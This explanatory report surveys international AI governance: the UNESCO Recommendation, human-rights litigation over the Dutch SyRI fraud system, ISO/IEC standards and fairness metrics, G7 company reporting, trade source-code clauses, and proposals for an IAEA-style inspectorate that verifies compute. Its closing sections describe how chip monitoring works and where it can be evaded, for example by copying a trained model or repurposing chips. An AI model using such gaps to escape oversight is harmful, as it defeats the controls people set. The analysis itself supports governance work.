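UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has an AI agreement with wider support than the European treaty, but it is not legally binding. All 193 states that were then members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, including China, which did not help draft the European treaty and has not signed it. The Recommendation calls on governments to protect fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, and it opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States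 was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

Many states could agree to the Recommendation partly because they gave up little by doing so. UNESCO's constitution obliges members to submit its recommendations to the competent national authorities and to report on what they have done. But a government that ignores the Recommendation faces no penalty, and one that carries out mass surveillance can dispute that the term applies to its practices. The Recommendation gives the refused claimant no right to an explanation and no complaints procedure, though she could quote it in a letter to her member of parliament.

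UNESCO's readiness assessments are more practical. A national team works through a long questionnaire about the country's laws, social conditions, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure. The resulting report describes the gaps and recommends reforms. In the claimant's country, the assessment might show that no law requires agencies to explain automated decisions and that the data protection office has nobody who can examine a model. These findings can help a government that wants to improve. The assessment also serves equitable access, because the questionnaire covers skills and computing facilities.

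Chile is the usual example of success. It was among the first countries to complete an assessment, and in May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. This timing suggests the assessment had some influence, but Chile had published an AI policy shortly before the Recommendation was adopted, and its bill sorts systems by risk much as EU law does. Governments that volunteer for an assessment may also have been planning reforms anyway. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare similar countries with and without assessments and check whether agencies changed what they did as well as what they published.

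The Recommendation has had some influence on other international rules. The Council of Europe lists it, along with principles from the OECD and the G7, among seven sets of texts that the negotiators of the AI treaty took into account. This is evidence that they used it, but not of how much it changed the treaty.

### What courts and UN bodies can already do

Existing human-rights law has stopped a system much like the one that scored the claimant. The Dutch government's SyRI programme combined personal data from different agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Campaign groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The UN's expert on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, had sent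 the court a brief against SyRI. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. A national court had applied an international treaty against its own government without an order from any international body.

If the national courts fail, a person in any of the Council's member states can go to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind governments. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court ruled that Russia had violated the rights to private life and free expression of a man who had staged a solo protest in the Moscow metro. The police had apparently used facial recognition to find him. But the judgment came almost four years after his arrest. By then the Council had expelled Russia, which no longer carries out the court's judgments.

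The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has similar authority over the states that accept it, mostly in Latin America, and Africa also has a regional court. The United States, China and India are not subject to any such court. For people in many other countries, a complaint to a UN committee is the only international option. The Human Rights Committee, for example, examines complaints under the main treaty on civil and political rights if the state has agreed to this procedure. Its findings carry some weight with judges and officials but are not binding.

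Other UN bodies can investigate and advise without waiting for a complaint. The committee against racial discrimination issued guidance in 2020 on police use of algorithmic profiling. A year later the UN human rights chief called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards exist. Her call was not binding, and many states ignored it.

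Courts and committees also usually need someone to complain. A claimant who does not know that software scored her family has no reason to suspect discrimination. The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) presents a Council-funded tool to help people detect algorithmic discrimination and find redress. The tool may help an equality office more than an individual, since one person's refusal letter rarely reveals a pattern.

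### Should national regulators deal with these harms alone?

There is a good case for leaving local harms to national regulators. They know the welfare system, speak the claimant's language and can demand the agency's files. They can also require the agency to correct the software for everyone, while a distant court may take years to decide one person's case. Countries also differ in how they balance privacy against fraud control. Ho and colleagues treat bias as a matter for domestic law, and the European treaty is largely consistent with this, since it gives states the main responsibility for protecting rights and leaves most details to them.

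By the five criteria, the international bodies do not look like substitutes for such a regulator. A government that discriminates on purpose has little reason to join the European treaty, so the treaty is unlikely to cover the worst cases. Once it is in force, a state that did not help draft it can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it. UNESCO has secured agreement from nearly every state, but on a text that is not binding.

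None of these bodies can routinely obtain an agency's data either. The Conference of the Parties will depend heavily on what governments report about themselves, and the readiness assessments depend on governments' cooperation. Only the regional courts can bind a state in an individual case. They have deep expertise in discrimination and privacy but rely on the parties and outside experts to explain a model. The treaty's general wording helps it keep pace with AI, because a duty to give people enough information to contest a decision will not go out of date with the next generation of models. Amending the treaty would be very slow, since every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

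The argument for purely national regulation is weakest where the government is at fault. A regulator may depend on the ministry it is supposed to investigate, and parliament may have voted for the system, as the Dutch parliament did with the law behind SyRI. An outside standard is valuable in such cases, even if no outside body enforces it, as long as independent national courts apply it. Where courts are not independent, neither the treaty nor the Recommendation would help a claimant much.

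Even an honest and capable regulator has trouble getting records that a foreign supplier keeps abroad. Parties to the treaty are supposed to cooperate and exchange relevant information, but it sets up no procedure for obtaining a company's documents in another country, and states outside the treaty have no obligations under it. The agency could insist on access to the records before it buys the software, but a welfare ministry in a small country may not have the bargaining power to get it unless many other buyers ask for the same documents.

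## What do technical standards and company reporting add?

International standards can help a small country's welfare ministry get records from a foreign software supplier, because they give buyers, suppliers and auditors a shared list of documents and tests. Companies' voluntary reports on how they manage AI might also help the ministry compare suppliers before it signs a contract.

### From fairness to something an auditor can check

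Many governments start from the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding text that the OECD adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. More than 40 governments have accepted the principles, which call for AI that respects human rights and fairness and is transparent, secure and accountable. The G20, whose members include China and India, drew on them for its own AI principles. The drafters of the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention largely adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. Shared terms make national rules easier to compare, but "fairness" is still too vague to audit against.

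An auditor examining the software that scored the benefits claimant would need to know which groups to compare and which outcome to count, such as a high score, a stopped payment or a wrongly stopped payment. She would also need the case records to calculate the difference between groups, and a limit on how large a difference is acceptable. ISO and IEC, which develop international standards through national member bodies, issued a technical report in 2021 that defines several measures of bias. The report leaves the choice of measure and limit to others.

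ISO/IEC 42001, their 2023 standard for managing AI, covers the organisation that makes or uses a system. Its annex lists 38 controls on matters such as impact assessment, data and relations with other companies, according to Linford & Co's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company must justify in writing why it includes or leaves out each control. The supplier of the fraud software might therefore have to show an auditor how it assessed the effects on claimants and where it got its training data. But 42001 sets no limit on differences between groups, so the supplier could hold a valid certificate while its model gave immigrant families higher scores.

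### From proposal to certificate

The value of a certificate also depends on the firm that issues it. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for firms that certify companies under 42001, and it was developed through a fairly typical process. Members of SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, first vote on whether to take on a project, and enough of them must offer experts to work on it. The experts write drafts and respond to comments. National bodies then vote on the full draft, which passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

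The ISO/IEC 42006 project reached the pre-draft stage on 27 January 2023 and the draft stage on 25 October 2023, according to the AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42006*. Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*, a standards catalogue entry, shows the draft had enough support to go forward by 17 October 2024. ISO (2025) published the standard the following July, almost two and a half years after the pre-draft stage began, and sells it for 159 Swiss francs.

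A company that wants a 42001 certificate hires a certification firm, whose auditors examine its documents and then its practice. The rules for certifiers, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, also cover how long an audit should take, later surveillance audits, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. The client pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient, so national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The form used by India's accreditor, NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), quotes a rule that certifiers may not also advise their 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. This removes one conflict of interest, but the client still chooses and pays its certifier.

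The experts on SC 42 formally represent national standards bodies, but many of them work for technology companies, consultancies or certification firms. ISO does not pay them, so their employers must cover their time and travel, often for years. A large developer can easily afford this, but a charity that advises benefit claimants probably cannot, and nor can the standards bodies of many poor countries. Consumer groups and other international organisations can get liaison status, which lets them comment but not vote. Kiden, Stahl and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Governance*, similarly complained that industry dominates consultation on AI governance and sidelines other communities. They drew on 13 survey responses and a call with 20 people, so this is informed opinion rather than a count of committee seats.

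### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Even a perfectly representative committee would face a mathematical problem. Suppose the welfare agency receives 1,000 claims from immigrant families and 1,000 from other families. Its records show that 20 per cent of the immigrant families' claims are fraudulent, compared with 10 per cent of the others. In each group, the software catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest ones.

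| | Immigrant families | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |

The software meets one accepted measure of fairness, equal error rates, because honest families in both groups are equally likely to be wrongly flagged. It fails another, predictive parity, because flags are correct 67 per cent of the time for immigrant families but only 47 per cent for other families.

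The supplier could correct this by cutting wrongful flags among other families from 90 to 40. Then 80 of the 120 flags on those families would be right, which is also 67 per cent. But only 4.4 per cent of honest families in that group would be flagged, compared with 10 per cent of honest immigrant families.

Better software would not necessarily solve this. Let p be the share of claims that are fraudulent, t the share of those that the software catches, and v the share of flags that are right. The share of honest claims that it flags is then

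p / (1 − p) × t × (1 − v) / v

If t and v are the same for both groups, the result still depends on p. Software that catches at least some fraud can therefore satisfy both measures only if the groups have the same fraud rate or the software never flags an honest claim. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017.

SC 42 can define both measures precisely, but it has no authority to decide whether protecting honest immigrant families from extra wrongful flags matters more than making every flag equally reliable. A parliament or court has to settle that, and it should also ask where the fraud rates came from, because the investigators' uneven checks may have exaggerated the difference between them. If the true rates were equal, the software could satisfy both measures, but the auditor could not tell from the same records whether they were equal. She would need a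 random sample of claims that investigators had checked equally thoroughly.

### What companies report

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has published companies' reports on how they follow it. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) analysed the first 24 reports. The companies answered 39 questions, including how they test for risks, protect privacy, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. Nine were Japanese, seven were American, and 18 had at least 250 employees. Chinese developers could not take part, because companies had to come from countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had accepted the OECD's principles.

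The answers were mostly general and hard to verify. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Thirteen reports covered the whole company, one focused on specific models and ten mixed the two, which makes them hard to compare. Some companies linked to other documents instead of answering properly. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which only asked whether a company did something. They also found benefits inside the companies, such as clearer responsibilities and a better view of gaps, but a ministry choosing between two suppliers would have learned much less from the answers.

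In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, which covers AI agents and has more structured questions that depend on whether an organisation develops models, builds applications or uses them. But as Saeri and colleagues note, companies still do not have to state which risks they face or which safeguard deals with which risk. A company could describe its procedures at length without naming any risk. *The Gender Code* (2025) notes that the underlying code does not mention gender, although its general duties to reduce risk could cover discrimination against women.

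On 30 November 2026 the OECD's register held 60 reports, 35 of them published since the start of October. Ten of the new reports came from France, which had none in the first round. France held the G7 presidency when the second version appeared, so active promotion probably helps. The new filers range from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to a South Korean school.

However, only about 20 of the more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version had done so by then. Amazon had not updated its 2025 report, and the French developer Mistral AI had not filed one at all. Both may still do so, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, but they face no penalty if they do not. The OECD is also unlikely to catch a misleading report, because it publishes reports without reviewing or verifying them.

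Most large companies say even less about AI risks. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including all of the top 100, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. They found that 32 per cent of the top 100 acknowledged none, and estimated that the same was true of 62 per cent of the top 1,000. In the top 100, 41 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 4 per cent acknowledged dangerous capabilities, which experts rank among the most severe risks. These figures measure what companies disclose, not how well they manage the risks.

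Saeri and colleagues want more standardised reporting and cite a precedent from climate policy. After Britain made listed companies report their emissions, the companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. This suggests that compulsory disclosure can change behaviour, although emissions are much easier to measure than fairness.

### Trade agreements and source code

Standards and company reports help outsiders examine AI, but some trade agreements limit what governments can demand to see. Their source-code clauses bar governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business. These clauses have a good reason, since governments could otherwise pass trade secrets to local competitors. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), compiled by an American technology industry association, quotes such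 clauses from all ten reciprocal trade agreements that the second Trump administration had concluded by August 2026. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures.

All ten clauses let regulators or courts demand code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. Only five, those for Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia, also exempt government procurement, so a welfare agency in those countries could insist on seeing the code before it buys.

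Under the India–EU text published in February 2026, a regulator could obtain a product's code after a claimant complained, but it might struggle to justify routine checks of every product before sale. Kushe (2026) makes this criticism in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*. Kushe's reading is plausible, though a regulator could argue that a scheduled audit counts as an inspection. The India–UK agreement helps regulators more because it expressly recognises "algorithmic accountability" and does not protect descriptions of an algorithm in documentation.

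An auditor could also do the fairness calculation above without source code, since it needs only the scores and the true outcomes. The clauses would matter more if they blocked that kind of testing too. Irion (2022) examined whether they could limit access to the technical interfaces auditors use to enter test cases and observe the results. In *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy*, Sanchez-Graells, Irion and colleagues (2024) recommended removing the clauses or revising them to allow for AI regulation.

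The World Trade Organization's e-commerce agreement has no source-code clause. The United States withdrew its support for one in October 2023 and did not join the final agreement, as Kanth (2026) reported in *MC14*. On 28 March 2026, 66 members adopted interim arrangements for bringing the agreement into force, according to eTrade for all's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). Under the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), 45 members must accept the agreement before it enters into force. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so 18 more would be enough. The parties may take up unresolved issues later, possibly including source code.

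For now, the clauses spread mainly through bilateral deals, some with strong enforcement. For example, if Bangladesh breaks its agreement and consultations fail, the United States may reimpose tariffs on all Bangladeshi imports, whereas companies that ignore the Hiroshima code face no comparable penalty.

### How well do standards and reporting fit?

The main strength of the standards bodies is expertise. SC 42 brings together people who know how to test and document AI systems, and both the United States and China take part. Small regulators can use its definitions instead of writing their own. The OECD does similar work on principles and reporting, but without China.

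Technical standards and company reporting are both much weaker on representation. Companies that sell AI can afford to help write the standards, while people who have lost benefits because of AI usually cannot. Access to information is also uneven. A certifier can inspect a company's internal records, but the public normally sees only the certificate, and readers of a Hiroshima report see only what the company chose to publish.

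The OECD is also faster than SC 42. It revised its reporting framework after 15 months, in time to add questions on agents, whereas a standard that takes more than two years to develop may describe outdated systems by the time it is published. Delay matters less for a management standard because the duty to assess a product's effects still makes sense when the product changes.

Neither body has much authority of its own, so governments and buyers have to supply it. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow officially recognised European standards are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A welfare ministry could require a 42001 certificate in its contracts, together with error rates for each group. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could also count a meaningful Hiroshima report in a bidder's favour. Such conditions influence suppliers that want the contract,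 but they would not stop a frontier developer that expected to gain far more by racing ahead.

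## Would an inspectorate like the nuclear one work for catastrophic AI risk?

Many proposals for restraining frontier developers copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The UN Secretary-General and the Pope were among those who called for a similar body for AI in 2023, as Belfield (2024) recounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. But the IAEA has narrower powers than these calls might suggest, and it depends heavily on a treaty that was agreed after the agency was founded.

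### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's founding statute, which took effect in 1957, lets the Agency check nuclear material that it has supplied or that a state has asked it to check. The statute does not oblige states to give up nuclear weapons or to open every facility to inspectors. Most states took on those duties under a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

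The treaty treats its parties unequally. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, which all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, must not help others to get nuclear weapons and must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other parties promise not to acquire such weapons, and they accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, the treaty promises them access to civilian technology. No party may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to them unless safeguards apply. Without the treaty, the IAEA could still send inspectors, but only where a state had agreed to let them in.

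Safeguards begin with accounting. A state declares its nuclear material, and the operator of each facility counts and measures what is there. Inspectors then compare the records with their own measurements. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg, 105 kg should remain. If inspectors find 103 kg, someone has to explain the missing 2 kg. It may only be a measurement error, since an error of 0.1 per cent at a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year comes to 8 kg. But the operator may also have been removing small amounts over time. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists cruder methods, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another facility during an inspection.

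How often inspectors need to visit depends on two figures. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into metal bomb components if everything else were ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
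|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The time the IAEA allows for detecting a theft should roughly match the conversion time, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA's significant quantities depend partly on its funding. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did too, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and it is already short of funds. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

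Accounting for nuclear material does not reveal a plant that a state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The Agency began work on stronger checks in 1993, and its board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations, but each state must accept it separately. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025, but 47 of them had not brought the protocol into force.

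The Agency can do little to punish a state that breaks its agreement. Its board can withdraw the Agency's own assistance and report the case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members, the same five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, can veto them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA stopped verification in Iran in June 2025, when Israel began attacking the country, and nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites there (IAEA, 2025). By November, earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran were back in effect, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025). According to a Lawfare analysis of how the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart handled Iran, Syria and Russia, proposals for an IAEA for AI must take such difficulties into account.

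Belfield replies that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable, which seems fair. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s, although alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also help explain this.

### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Proposals for AI safeguards substitute compute for fissile material because advanced chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. The table shows the main parallels that Krawec, Belfield and others have drawn.

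| Nuclear safeguards | Proposed AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declared material and facilities | Chip registry and a hardware inventory for each data centre | Nobody can yet compel companies to submit them |
| Significant quantity | Training threshold, measured in calculations | The right number changes as algorithms improve |
| Material balance | Comparing records of chips made and sold with chips on site | A distant customer can use a chip without moving it |
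| Seals and cameras | Remote checks on a chip's location and activity | They reveal little about what the chip is calculating |
| Inspections | Visits to see whether anyone has tampered with the chips | Companies fear for their trade secrets |
| Search for undeclared sites | Satellite images, power use and published information | A small data centre is hard to spot |

Belfield estimates that a registry could start with reports from only six companies: the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each advanced chip would have its own identity number, and the registry would record every sale. If a chip disappeared, the last registered holder would have to account for it.

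Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an operator had tampered with 5 per cent of the chips in a large data centre, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one tampered chip. If the operator had tampered with only 0.5 per cent, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. But a frontier training run needs so many chips that small diversions matter less than they would with plutonium.

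Auditors could do some checks remotely. They could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a hundredth of a second must be within about 1,500 km. A late answer may mean that someone has moved it. Auditors could also send challenges to randomly chosen chips to look for unreported training runs. This check would show whether a chip is in use but not what it is working on, which protects the company's secrets but limits what the check can prove.

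Krawec rated the feasibility of three tools in detail. A public database of company announcements, research papers, leaks and shipping records scored highest because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers came next. Compulsory hardware inventories scored lowest because they require an international body that can demand them. But the tools that are easiest to introduce are also the ones a secret project could most easily evade.

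The training threshold would serve as AI's significant quantity. Belfield reports that by 2024, 10^26 calculations, or a hundred million billion billion, had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. Regulators use this measure because they often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. The 8 kg threshold for plutonium is based on physics, but nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous, so the AI threshold is closer to an informed guess.

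### An agency backed by a chip treaty

Belfield proposes two institutions that would reinforce each other, as the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty do. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and states follow them, and promote access to the technology. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. This would give the agency a way to enforce its standards without depending on the Security Council.

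The threat would be serious because advanced chips go out of date too quickly to be stockpiled for long. A country that lost access would soon fall behind, but it could regain access by complying. Belfield also considers chips that need regular permission from an outside party to keep working. If someone diverted a batch, that party could withhold permission, and the chips would slow down or stop.

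Belfield would build all this gradually. Government safety institutes would test models and agree on methods, and summits would turn those methods into common standards. Monitoring would begin by simply checking whether companies had published what they promised, and inspections of data centres would come last. The plan relied partly on national rules that have proved fragile. For example, in January 2025, four months after Belfield's paper, President Trump revoked the American order requiring developers to report very large training runs.

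The proposal also has a membership problem. Belfield thinks the agency would most likely consist of American allies, without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to existing chip controls, and fears of espionage. Such a group could control most of the chip supply, since the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But without China as a member, the agency could only slow Chinese developers down, not assure either side that the other was holding back.

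States that import chips might also resent a system that others control. Belfield acknowledges that critics could accuse the agreement of repeating the Non-Proliferation Treaty's divide between states allowed a dangerous capability and states denied it. *Who watches the watchers* examined 128 historical arms-control agreements and found that monitoring powers and the burden of compliance tended to grow together, while members' power to contest decisions lagged behind. This is a good reason to include an appeals procedure from the start, though it does not prove that agreements with this imbalance collapse.

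### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead models its proposed International AI Organization on the regulation of aviation, shipping and finance. The organization would check whether each country had adopted the agreed safety standards and could enforce them, and would then certify the country. National regulators would deal with the companies, which the organization would not routinely inspect itself.

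Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. For example, a country that let its developers train frontier models without any safety assessment would lose its certificate, and its companies could no longer sell AI services, or goods that depended on them, in participating markets. Those companies would then have a reason to press their government for better regulation.

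A certified country would need to license models trained with more than a set number of calculations (10^24, for example), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to account for all the chips they bought, report frontier training by their customers, and turn away unlicensed developers.

The most original part of the plan is its enforcement. Punishing cheats is a burden that states tend to leave to one another, so Trager and colleagues suggest requiring each state to write trade restrictions into its own law as a condition of certification. Punishment would then be automatic unless states acted together to prevent it. They cite parts of maritime regulation where this has worked, but warn that the arrangement could collapse if a few key markets left.

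This model protects trade secrets better than an IAEA for AI would, because no foreign inspector needs to enter a developer's data centre. That matters to states with leading companies, since some governments are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. But the organisation would depend on national regulators to report honestly, and a government that wanted its own companies to get ahead could adopt strict rules and enforce them weakly.

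Withdrawing a certificate would also be hardest in the cases that matter most. The Financial Action Task Force, which monitors measures against money laundering and is one of the models for the plan, had only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar on its blacklist in 2025. Refusing American or Chinese AI would hurt the countries that refused it much more than cutting off Myanmar's banks does. Trager and colleagues also admit that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. Their plan covers only civilian AI, so a secret military project would remain outside it. They chose this limit because they expected military agreements to take longer and serious risks to appear first in the private sector.

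### Recent work on verification

A later paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorts methods by how much cooperation they require. A state can use satellites and intelligence without the other side's help, but it needs the other side's consent for inspections and interviews. Checks built into chips need rules about the hardware itself. A suspicious government would want all three kinds, because a cheating state can refuse consent just when inspections are needed.

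*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes starting the checks in chip factories. Inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees would establish how many chips each factory made and whether the chips had the agreed controls built in. It also considers shared export controls but finds them hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* tests several possible agreements under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. This is sensible because a method that works only between friendly governments would be of little use between governments that distrust each other.

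States may also never use the inspection powers that a treaty gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member's territory, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* noted that no state had ever done so. A government may hold back because it fears retaliation or does not want to reveal how it learned of a suspicious site. An AI agency that relied on such requests might never receive any, so routine inspections on a fixed schedule would probably work better.

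The most far-reaching draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban large-scale AI training but let people keep using existing services such as ChatGPT. A technical body would verify how chips were used and could restrict their operation, for example by limiting the numerical precision of their calculations so that inspectors could tell AI work from other computing. If the available checks could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors or approved devices would continuously confirm that it stayed off.

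This default protects the agreement if verification fails, and the owners of the chips bear the losses. But a shutdown could also do enormous harm to hospitals, banks and others that depend on those data centres. The United States and China would also have to let an international body order their leading companies to shut down equipment, which is far more than either has accepted from the IAEA.

### Where the comparison breaks down

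The IAEA has never had to restrain the strongest powers. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept some safeguards, but only on facilities they have volunteered. An agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China first, so American and Soviet arms control is a closer precedent. In the early 1970s the two sides used satellites and other intelligence to check compliance because the Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections. It accepted them only in 1987, in a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

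A second difference is that software can be copied. The material balance works because stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts. A thief who copies a trained model removes neither the original nor any chips, so a count of chips would not reveal the theft. Safeguards on compute can therefore control who trains a dangerous model, but they do much less to control who obtains it once it exists. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop organised cybercriminals or insiders, let alone a capable state. An inspectorate would need to check the security of models as well as the number of chips.

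Thresholds also become less effective as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues cited a tenfold fall in training costs every two years, and a fall that fast complicates a treaty. The table assumes a 90-day training run on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice.

| Year | Calculations needed for the same ability | Chips needed |
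|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | About 32,000 |
| 2028 | 10^25 | About 3,200 |
| 2030 | 10^24 | About 320 |

Newer chips would reduce these numbers further. By 2030, a data centre could train the model with a third of the number of chips that would require a licence in Trager and colleagues' example. Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to adjust the training threshold as algorithms improve. Belfield, however, expects thresholds to rise, so that they continue to cover only the few largest projects. A rising threshold keeps the burden low and suits an agreement about who leads in AI. But if an ability is dangerous no matter who has it, the threshold has to fall, and inspectors must monitor more and more sites.

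Dangerous and harmless AI work also use the same hardware. Uranium enriched to 5 per cent for a reactor can't be used in a bomb, and enriching it further takes time and special equipment. In a data centre, though, the chips that answer customers' questions by day could train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors would have to find out how the owner is using the chips, which is harder than counting them.

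Finally, private companies own most of the facilities. They have trade secrets to protect and the money to lobby against inspections. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry opposed a proposed system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the convention, and the outside world learned the details from defectors.

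Belfield's main reply to such objections is that training requires physical infrastructure, even though the trained model may be intangible. He estimated that by 2030 the largest training runs could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Such a site would be difficult to hide. The supply chain also has fewer companies than the nuclear one. Each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies. The controls would not affect ordinary computing, because the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

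These are good reasons to think that inspectors could find the largest projects. They are much weaker reasons to think that inspectors could find a small group that retrains a stolen model, or a developer that catches up later with better algorithms. Belfield concedes that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites. An inspectorate might therefore provide only temporary protection, by watching projects at the frontier. That could still be valuable if researchers used the time to make models safer and governments used it to prepare for misuse.

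### Can a treaty keep up?

Negotiators may not have much time either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, reported that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, time horizons double about 3.3 times a year, which is roughly a tenfold increase. If negotiators took a year to agree on a treaty, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. By then, a test that seemed demanding when talks began could be useless.

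The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried, although the time horizons were much less certain. A doubling time 10 per cent longer or shorter would make the yearly rise about eightfold or thirteenfold, respectively.

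But performance on tests may not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's were growing much more slowly than projected. So the tenfold rise may overstate how fast the danger grows. But even a much slower rise would be a problem for a treaty, given how long the nuclear system took to build.

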